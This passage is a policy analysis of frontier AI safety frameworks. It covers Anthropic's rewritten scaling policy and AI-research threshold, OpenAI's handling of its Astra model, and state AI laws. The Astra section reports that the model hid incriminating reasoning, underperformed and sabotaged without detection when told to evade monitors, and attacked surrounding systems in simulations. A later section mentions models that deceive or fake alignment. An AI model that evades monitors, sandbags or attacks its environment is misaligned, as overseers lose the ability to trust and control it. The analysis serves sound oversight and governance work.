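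Anthropic had reason to rely on a forecast, because much of its evidence consisted of what it called lagging indicators. A test score reflects how well research went some months earlier, when people were designing and training the model. It takes several models to tell a faster trend from one unusually good release. METR's study covered a full year of faster progress, and the lower end of its confidence interval was still only 1.5. A company that insisted on being 95% sure of a doubling would have had to wait longer, and if the pace really had doubled, each year of waiting would have brought two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

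Better tests may not shorten the wait. Ten days after the determination, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

A forecast gives more time to prepare, but outsiders have little to check it against. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much faster they would make its research, or when. METR could not discuss Anthropic's forecasts for those models. Here the company forecast that it had met the threshold, but the same wording equally allows a company to forecast that it has not.

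The prospectus also gave Anthropic unusual reasons to make the disclosure. A company that hides a known risk from investors may face lawsuits, a harsher penalty than any in its safety policy. Some investors will be glad to hear that a company's research is speeding up. It is therefore hard to tell how much the safety policy contributed to the disclosure.

### What the policy required

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, its policy commits it to:

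- complete ambitious research projects on protecting itself against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats from employees and from AI systems;
- assess systematically how Claude tends to behave, partly by studying the model's internal workings;
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its public reward schemes together;
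- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with a review by at least one independent outsider.

None of these would normally stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Version 2.2 was much stricter. It required protection against theft by state-level attackers and a pause in training if Anthropic could not secure a model. The current policy lists a similar level of security, and strong evidence that a model has no dangerous goals, as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

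The policy does require a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay until its own precautions are as good. Both provisions depend on knowing a lot about rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

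The determination led to little new work because some of what was required had been under way long before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met its goal for finding ways round its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. For this, Anthropic built an automated system and compared the results with those of outsiders who had attacked its biological weapons filters between April and September.

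### The measures of 30 November

Anthropic did slow down three weeks later. On 30 November its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It would also pause general releases of new advanced models and observe a 14-day waiting period.

Neither of the reasons given for these measures is that Anthropic had met its threshold, although the timing might suggest that they were a response to the trigger. Amodei introduced the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards five principles that he wants to see in legislation, one of which is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the release pause is meant to let safety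 and security measures keep up with development.

Other evidence also suggests that the measures were discretionary. The policy's list of responses at the threshold contains no six-week delay, release pause or waiting period, though Anthropic had made clear in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit. The company was also interested in slowing down before the determination. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported in October that it was planning a policy on the speed of AI development. Version 3.4, from July, was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, so the company had not made the new measures standing commitments.

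The determination may still have influenced the decision. Executives would find it awkward to tell investors that the company had crossed a safety threshold and then carry on as before. But if the measures were discretionary, Anthropic can also end them when it chooses. Amodei still considers a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Whether the trigger worked

The best argument that the trigger worked is that Anthropic acted before it had proof. It had allowed itself to act on expectations, and it did so while it still judged its newest model to be below the threshold. Some of the protections were ready by then, and METR had examined the company's evidence from the inside. Anthropic was well prepared compared with OpenAI, which had to work out much of its response to Astra after the model existed.

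However, the acceleration had begun about a year earlier. An earlier trigger might have helped. Until February, Anthropic's trigger was a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job, which would probably arrive before one that doubled the pace of progress. The current policy mentions that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier thresholds with milder responses, but it has none for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's study as showing no clear obstacle to further acceleration, and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allows that the estimates may be wrong or that obstacles may appear. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, though, the trigger left too little time to build some safeguards.

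Other critics object to Anthropic's direction, however well it monitors its progress. Before Amodei announced the November measures, the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

The measures that followed only partly address that criticism. AI speeds up research inside the company, where staff can use models that the public never sees, so pausing general releases does little to slow it directly. Delaying pretraining is more relevant, but even if a six-week delay set Anthropic back a full six weeks, a company moving at 1.9 times its old pace would still average about 1.7 times that pace over the year. The real loss may be smaller, because researchers can keep improving algorithms with the models they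 already have.

The weak response is a more serious fault than the late warning, because better measurement would not have fixed it. Even if METR had proved in July that Anthropic's pace had doubled, the policy would have required the same research projects, logs and reports, and in most circumstances would still have let the company start training its next model.

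## When a plan may be rewritten: learning or escape

Anthropic's policy required little in November 2026 because the company had rewritten it in February and dropped the stricter requirements of version 2.2. That rewrite has caused more argument than any other change to a safety framework.

Companies have to be able to change their plans. If Anthropic could not have revised its 2023 policy, it would still be bound by a threshold for self-copying that it stopped believing in within about a year. But a company that can change its plan whenever it likes has committed itself to very little, because it can withdraw an inconvenient promise before having to act on it.

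### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic used to call its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out that this implied a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that wording.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its ASL-3 safeguards or something at least as strong, from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, such as protecting model weights against government hackers. It promises to argue for the second set of measures but does not commit to adopting them alone. It has also stopped setting out safety levels above ASL-3. For more capable models, it instead describes the case a developer should be able to make, for example that even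 a well-resourced group would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. One goal is to propose a "regulatory ladder", a set of rules that become stricter as risks grow. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try to avoid lowering one simply because it cannot meet it. All full-time employees can read the unredacted version, so they can tell if the company quietly drops something.

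The other document is the Risk Report, which covers every public model and any internal model that could pose significant extra risk. In it, Anthropic must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of rivals' models. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Version 2.2 only required Anthropic to inform them of such decisions, so the new policy is stricter in this respect.

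Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. But it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, and they found no explanation in the policy.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its test results fell in the "zone of ambiguity", where Anthropic could justify taking precautions itself but could not make a strong case that others should take them.

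Anthropic also argued that it could not build some of the higher safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that grades the security of model weights on a scale. RAND considered its fifth level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hackers in the world, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise level five. However, the standard Anthropic moved to its list for the industry is roughly level four, and the company gave much less evidence that level four was out of reach.

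Anthropic's third reason was that governments had acted slowly. American policy had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and Anthropic no longer expected government help by the time it needed the higher safeguards. It argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

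Karnofsky, who led the rewrite after joining Anthropic, also worried about incentives. If declaring that a model has reached a threshold would stop the company's work, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model has not reached it. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its AI-research threshold fits this argument, because it came when doing so would have few consequences for the company. Lighter consequences make such warnings more honest, but also less useful, because the public gets less protection after them.

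Anthropic knew some of this from the start. It says it recognised in 2023 that a single company might find the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve, and Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment discussed the danger that careful companies would fall behind. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned that thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected and that governments would not intervene soon. The ambiguity is mainly a reason to redesign the triggers. The lack of government action is a reason to doubt that a pause by one company would help, but Williams and Freund argue that it is also a reason for Anthropic to campaign much harder for regulation.

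### How binding the promise had been

Each main version of the policy gave Anthropic a different way out:

| Version | When Anthropic could do less | What it had to do in return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Consult government authorities and, as far as possible, present its case in public |
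| 2.0 (October 2024) | If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | By default, unless it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards | Explain the risk in a Risk Report, with approval from the board and the Trust if it relies on comparisons with rivals |

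Anthropic's 2023 policy did not allow it to lower safeguards because of ordinary competition, but from October 2024 the policy allowed this if a rival was careless enough. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the commitments in the old policy were conditional in principle. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic changed the rule without claiming that the conditions for using its escape clause had been met. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

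A close reading of the policy showed that the board could always amend it, but some of Anthropic's staff had described the promise in much stronger terms. Mowshowitz (2026) collected several examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic complained that the first version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, accused the critic of not having read it and quoted its promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast.

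Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been explaining where the policy's lines were, and had not said that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought that much of the first version's text and many statements by staff had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgement, including his own.

Anthropic therefore had the right to make the change, but it had benefited from people's belief that it would not. People who took a job there or defended the company because of the 2023 text have a stronger complaint than those who did so after October 2024, when the broader escape clause was public.

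### Whether Anthropic was right to drop it

Karnofsky defends revision by arguing that nobody knows enough about future AI to choose binding promises well. A bad promise can put safety staff to work on the wrong problem, and if it is burdensome and brings little benefit, it may turn people against safety rules in general. He would rather set goals that are ambitious but achievable. On this view, people should judge each revision by whether it improves the policy and not assume that loosening a promise is dishonourable.

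The ASL-3 safeguards support part of this. Anthropic had a demanding but achievable goal and built better filters to meet it. But it was also supposed to hold back its models if it failed, so this case doesn't show that a goal works as well without a penalty. The Roadmap is a test of whether it does. Anthropic met one of the Roadmap's goals almost three months early, though it had chosen the goal and judged the result itself.

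Many critics do not think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought abandoning it was right, but wanted people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word, but objected that it had broken promises people relied on, which would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. He also disputed Karnofsky's complaint that people treated the commitments as too rigid. Public anger at broken promises was the main way they were enforced, so a company that objects to this anger is objecting to being held to its promises.

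Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. He said that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was committed to doing as well or better. Mowshowitz and Habryka answered that Anthropic should stop using the word "committed" for what it only intended. The choice of word affects what other people do, because a rival or a regulator can plan around a commitment but can learn from an intention only what the company expects to do if nothing changes.

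Chris Painter of METR supported the new emphasis on reporting risks, but feared that without a threshold that could halt development, danger might increase gradually and never set off an alarm. A Risk Report every few months could accurately describe each small increase without ever prompting anyone to stop.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought the company could keep its promise and fall behind, use the escape clause and play down the extra risk from its models, or drop the promise and say why, and they preferred the last option. They still wanted firmer commitments, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for the Roadmap's goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise but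 not the reports.

Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining by at least six weeks, the closest it has come to such a pause. The delay supports Karnofsky's view that a company may hold back without having promised to. But Anthropic can end the delay at will, so it gives competitors little reason to wait too.

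### How OpenAI kept its rule and interpreted it

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision. It is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one respect, because OpenAI must confirm that the rival has already acted, whereas Anthropic could respond to a rival that was about to do so. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

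OpenAI could meet this last condition with only a basic filter if the rival had no protection against misuse. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully raise the overall risk, but a company can often say this truthfully once somebody else has released a dangerous model. Criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, so a second source adds little. A third company can then reason in the same way. By that point, no company can reduce the danger much by restoring its safeguards alone, although all of them together could.

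OpenAI did not invoke the provision for Astra. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. In April 2025, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out a Critical rating and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls. Work that met them could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking abilities, and contrasted the decision with Anthropic's retreat in February.

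The slowdown was short. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had evidence that the safeguards had improved. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other safeguards are meant to catch the requests Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)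 reports that OpenAI warned the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

The evidence on monitoring was less encouraging. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controlled this text better than Sol did and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stressed that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Within a month, however, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

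OpenAI kept the wording of its promise to "halt further development" but in practice interpreted it as pausing the parts of development that fell short of the new controls. That may have been sensible, since a complete halt could also have stopped the work needed to make Astra safer. But reinterpreting a rule, unlike rewriting it, may leave outsiders with no second version to compare. Anthropic retreated further in 2026, but outsiders could see the change more easily.

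### How to tell learning from escape

A company that has learned something and one that wants to get out of a promise may both announce that the old rule was too rigid. Outsiders cannot know what the executives were thinking, but they can look at how and when the company changed the rule.

Because of time inconsistency, a developer is most tempted to weaken a rule when a model is close to triggering it. A change made earlier is easier to trust, and it is more honest than silently breaking the rule later. But an early change also attracts less attention than breaking a promise once the developer has a dangerous model, so it still needs a good explanation.

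A company's explanation for changing its plan should include something it did not know when it made the promise, and the new evidence should concern the part of the plan that changed. If a laboratory study shows that a biology test exaggerates danger, the company has a reason to replace the test, but not to shorten the notice it gives before releasing a model. If the company would have left the rule alone had the study shown that the test understates danger, it was probably looking for a reason to loosen the rule.

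A company may loosen a rule in good faith, because some early rules really are too strict. Outsiders can learn more from the pattern over several changes. Suppose that a company that is honestly learning loosens a rule half the time and tightens it half the time, while a company trying to escape its commitments always loosens. One loosening doubles the odds that the company is escaping, and three in a row multiply them by eight, which would raise an initial probability of one in five to two in three. Real revisions are harder to score, since one new version may tighten some rules and loosen others. Anthropic's changelog includes changes in both directions. In March 2025, for example, the company added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme.

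Notice of a change gives employees and outsiders a chance to find mistakes and object before it takes effect. Approval is a stronger check if it comes from someone who gains nothing from releasing the model. A chief executive who proposes a looser rule and a board that shares the company's commercial interests may both be sincere, but they face much the same pressure.

Version 3.0 can be compared on these points with a much smaller change that Anthropic made in version 2.2, when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard:

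| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the trigger near? | Yes. Anthropic activated ASL-3 about a week later | Partly. It had not reached the levels that might have forced a pause, but could no longer easily rule out the lower AI-research level |
| New evidence | None given | More than two years of ambiguous tests and slow government action |
| Direction | Looser | Looser on pausing and future safeguards, tighter on reporting |
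| Notice | Little before the standard applied | Staff saw drafts for at least three months, but the public saw the policy on the day it took effect |
| Who had to approve it | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board |

The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. In May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to every sophisticated insider and every insider whom a state had compromised. It reasoned that a catastrophe involving known weapons would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get that access by defeating the filters than by theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For the lower AI-research level, Anthropic was more concerned about sabotage by the model than about theft.

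These are reasonable arguments, but Anthropic could have made all of them when it wrote the standard in October 2024. Protecting the weights from its own most skilled engineers would also have been very hard by May. If that influenced the decision, Anthropic did not mention it in the changelog. The change looks more like escape than learning, although it may have added little to the risk of a biological attack.

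Version 3.0 comes out better because Anthropic explained it at length, had real experience to draw on, and acted before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But Anthropic had known since 2023 that rivals might not follow, and the new version also removed the lower AI-research level two weeks after the company had said that ruling out that level was becoming subjective. The Risk Reports look like learning, but Anthropic could have introduced them without giving up the pause. Dropping the pause looks more like an escape, though Anthropic probably would not have kept that promise.

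Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to either change. The company had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about version 3.0, but the Trust had no veto. According to Mowshowitz, the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release, although some staff had been discussing a similar policy since January 2025. That year of discussion gave Anthropic plenty of time to consult the people who had relied on the old promise.

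### Honouring promises nobody wrote

A company can avoid all these tests by never making a promise. One proposed response is retroactive if-then commitments, in which a company acts as though it had written commitments several years ago and puts in place the safeguards it would have promised then.

Supporters of this idea imagine a commitment written in 2020 to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close. On this view, companies should now pause at least until safety researchers agree on what safeguards the behaviour requires and the companies put them in place. Some ambiguity in the evidence would not matter, because the commitment would apply to systems that look dangerous as well as those that definitely are.

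The proposal is a useful answer to Painter's worry about gradual change. People who work with deceptive models every day may come to see deception as an ordinary fault, while someone in 2020, with no product to sell, might have considered it a reason to stop. But nobody can check what a company would have written, so its critics will imagine a strict promise and its executives a lenient one. People in 2020 also knew less about which signs mattered, and might have chosen one as unhelpful as Anthropic's early threshold for self-copying. Waiting for safety researchers to agree could take a very long time, since they disagree about much simpler questions.

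Companies have published their safety commitments since 2023, so the old versions are available for comparison. With each new model, Anthropic could state what versions 1.0 and 2.2 of its policy would have required and explain why it no longer does those things. OpenAI could do the same with its December 2023 framework. Readers could then see how far each company had moved from its old rules, though neither would have to follow them.

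## Plans that fix some parts and leave others open

In February 2026, Anthropic redefined a threshold and dropped its promise to pause in the same revision of its plan. A company can separate such decisions by agreeing in advance which parts of the plan its staff can revise freely and which they can change only with difficulty. Adaptive pathways already work this way. The Thames planners, for example, fixed the level of protection but allowed the dates to change.

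Fixing a part of the plan early helps if the company will be more tempted to change it once a dangerous model exists, while leaving it open helps if the company will probably learn that its first attempt was wrong. Some parts meet both conditions and need more care.

### Seven parts of a plan

A plan's objective, meaning the harm the company wants to prevent and how much risk it will accept, should be fixed, because test results don't change how bad a pandemic would be. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* takes this approach by defining catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how such a plan works. The developer lists intolerable outcomes and the ways someone could use a model to cause them, then tests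 whether its model could "uniquely enable" any of these. The scenarios stay relevant as models change. But making "uniquely" a permanent part of the test is risky, because once one company has released a dangerous model, later models no longer uniquely enable the same harm.

A plan should also fix the duty to monitor and where it applies, but leave the methods open. In 2026, OpenAI had monitoring tools but did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. A standing duty to monitor all such runs would have ruled out that gap, whichever software the company used.

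The plan should also name the decision-maker before test results are available. If executives can choose a reviewer after seeing the results, they can choose one who will agree with them.

The default action is what the company does when the evidence is unclear, the safeguards are late or the reviewers disagree. Time inconsistency threatens this part of the plan more than any other, because a default has little value if executives can rewrite it when it would apply. METR found that company policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate, but Anthropic has since dropped most of its halting conditions.

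A plan should leave trigger values open, since a cut-off such as Anthropic's 2.8 suits only one generation of models and tests. But staff should set each model's value before testing the model. Otherwise they can look at the score and choose a number just above it.

Safeguard details should stay open as well. Attackers keep finding new ways around filters, and a plan that prescribed the filters of 2024 would require a company to keep using outdated ones. The plan can fix what the safeguards must achieve, such as how long they must withstand skilled attackers.

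The company should set a deadline for each review but allow it to happen earlier. If people hold a review only when they feel the need, they may never hold one that could delay a product. California law, for example, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service.

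The open parts can undermine the fixed ones. A company that cannot change its promise to pause could keep raising the cut-off that triggers a pause, so that no model ever reaches it. To prevent this, it could announce each new cut-off before the next round of tests and publish the results under both the old and new values, so that everyone can see when a model fails under the old one but passes under the new one.

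### When the evidence is unclear

Under a precautionary default, a company acts as though a model has crossed the threshold unless testers can rule that out. Anthropic followed this rule when it activated ASL-3. The main argument for the rule is that it encourages thorough testing, because the company has to act whenever the evidence is too incomplete to rule out a crossing. If a company had to act only on proof of danger, it would gain by testing lightly, since light testing is less likely to find that proof.

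No test can rule out a capability completely, so "rule out" has to mean that the probability is low enough. How low depends on what the response costs. If the company does nothing, its expected loss is the probability of danger multiplied by the loss. If it responds, it pays the cost of the response whether or not the model is dangerous. It should therefore respond when:

**probability that the model has crossed the threshold > cost of responding ÷ loss prevented**

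Meteorologists use the same rule to decide when a forecast of frost justifies gritting the roads.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of $50 billion. A filter that costs $1 billion and prevents the loss is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. A six-month pause that also prevents the loss but costs $20 billion is worthwhile only if that probability is above 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

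Now suppose the tests are ambiguous, and experts' estimates of the probability range from 5% to 30%. The expected loss then ranges from 2.5, which is more than the filter costs, to 15, which is less than the pause costs. All the experts should therefore want the filter and oppose the pause, even though their estimates differ by up to a factor of six. This is why Anthropic could reasonably add filters to Claude Opus 4 on evidence that would not have justified a long pause.

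With these figures, the precautionary default makes sense for the filter. If the company paused whenever the probability was above 2%, it could lose 20 to avoid an expected loss of little more than 1.

The rule uses the loss that the response prevents, which may be much less than the whole loss. If the filter stops four-fifths of the harm, it prevents a loss of 40 and is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2.5%. A pause could then prevent a further loss of at most 10, so a pause costing 20 would not be worthwhile even if the model were certain to be dangerous. This supports the usual form of an if-then commitment, in which the company pauses only if its safeguards are not good enough.

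Rivals change the calculation in a similar way. If a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model, one company's pause may prevent only half the loss, and the probability has to be above 80% to justify pausing. If the pause prevents a loss of less than 20, no probability is high enough. This is roughly Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. A joint pause would prevent more of the loss, but its total cost would also be higher because every company would bear a share.

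### Where the decision rule fails

The rule doesn't help when people cannot estimate the probability. If one expert puts it at 1% and another at 60%, they disagree about the filter as well as the pause. Averaging their estimates only hides the problem, because the answer then depends on which experts the company invited.

The loss may be even harder to estimate. If it is 5,000 instead of 50, the company should pause at any probability above 0.4%. Someone who thinks the loss could include human extinction will want a pause on almost any evidence, while an executive who wants to release the model can reach the opposite conclusion by choosing a smaller loss. Both can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree because they start with different figures for the loss.

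A company may also count only its own losses. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost it a tenth of the total harm, it will put the harm at 5 where the public would put it at 50. It will then add the filter only above 20% and never pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that complying with AI law should not protect companies from liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees, but does not think liability is enough on its own. He is probably right, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

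The company, or preferably a regulator, can still agree on the loss and the cut-offs before anyone knows which product they will delay. The figures may be poor, but nobody will have chosen them to allow a particular release. When nobody can estimate the probability of irreversible harm, the precautionary default is a good substitute for that estimate if the safeguards are cheap and reversible. It is a much worse substitute if the safeguard is an expensive pause, because the pause will never end if testers can never rule out the danger.

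### Reviews, graded responses and expiry dates

A company that cannot justify a long pause may still be able to justify a short one to find out more, which is a reason to have a trigger start a review instead of a full response. Suppose a six-month pause costs 20, a two-week hold costs about 1.5, and two weeks of further tests would show whether the model is dangerous. If it is, the company spends 20 on the full pause and avoids a loss of 50, a net gain of 30. The hold is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 5% (1.5 ÷ 30), while an immediate six-month pause is worthwhile only above 40% (20 ÷ 50).

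That calculation assumes that the tests settle the question. The waiting period Anthropic announced in November 2026 is also two weeks, but the laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks, and its result was still unclear. A review can also become a formality that always ends in approval. The best protection is to withhold wider access until the reviewers have published their conclusion, so that the company gains nothing by delaying them.

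Graded responses extend the same idea, so that the company does not have to choose between doing nothing and stopping. With a loss of 50, it might add filters above 2%, limit the model to vetted customers above 10% if this costs 5, and pause above 40%. But graded responses require tests that can distinguish 10% from 40%, which saturated tests cannot do. A company may also find it easy to take the smaller steps and then argue that they make pausing unnecessary. Sometimes that will be true, so somebody other than the product team should check.

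An expiry date forces the company to look at a decision again. Expiry dates are most useful for permissions and trigger values. When permission to offer a model expires, for example, the company has to make its case again or withdraw the model. Expiry dates are dangerous for safeguards, because a company can escape a promise to pause by doing nothing until it expires. Even with permissions, people may renew them automatically, especially when thousands of customers depend on the model.

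### Outside judges and promises that depend on rivals

An outside judge could decide whether a model has reached a trigger, but companies have mostly kept this power for themselves. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's February policy requires independent review of a Risk Report only if both the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and the company has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do more. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to work with them, since a new organisation needs to know it will have customers.

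Amodei has since proposed that legislation provide for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. They can see far more than an auditor who receives a finished report, but they depend on the company for access and may hesitate to offend it. They may also be slow. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, longer than the gap between some recent models. The company also keeps control of the decision if evaluators can only give opinions.

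In a stronger arrangement, a public body would choose the evaluator and the company would pay a fixed fee. The evaluator's finding would take effect automatically unless the company's board publicly overruled it.

Making commitments conditional on what rivals do addresses the fear of falling behind, but it can also leave every company waiting for the others to act. Suppose two companies will each use a strong safeguard only if the other does. The outcome depends on where they start. If both start without the safeguard, neither will adopt it, but if both start with it and may drop it only after the other has, both will keep it. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic moved from the second arrangement towards the first in February 2026, by starting from a lower level of protection that it would raise if others raised theirs.

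Starting high also has a weakness, because one false report that a rival has dropped its safeguards could lead both companies to drop theirs. An outside judge is particularly useful here, since neither company can inspect the other's unreleased models.

### What the law fixes

Two US states, the European Union and the White House have each settled some parts of these plans, but none has set the capability at which a company must act.

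| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it fixes | What companies decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Who must comply, what counts as catastrophic risk, what companies must publish and report | Their thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Who must comply, duties to publish and report, penalties | The content of their safety protocols |
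| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law | The main kinds of risk, and the parts that a framework must have | Where each risk level begins and what risk is acceptable |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee | The standards for their controls |

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that some duties, such as publishing transparency reports, apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

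A large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its own thresholds, but the law fixes the kind of harm they should address. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Counsel Stack). The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists further duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to a summary of the bill on CalMatters.

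The duty to comply is the most important, because it makes a company's promise a legal obligation for as long as the promise stays in the framework. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so California may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendment in March 2026. The law requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols. The text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page also covers reporting, violations and rulemaking. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new state office will have the power to make rules, so New York may be able to specify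 some duties further without passing another law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that this office will evaluate large developers. The state's attorney general can sue companies that fail to report or that make false statements, but the public cannot sue under the Act.

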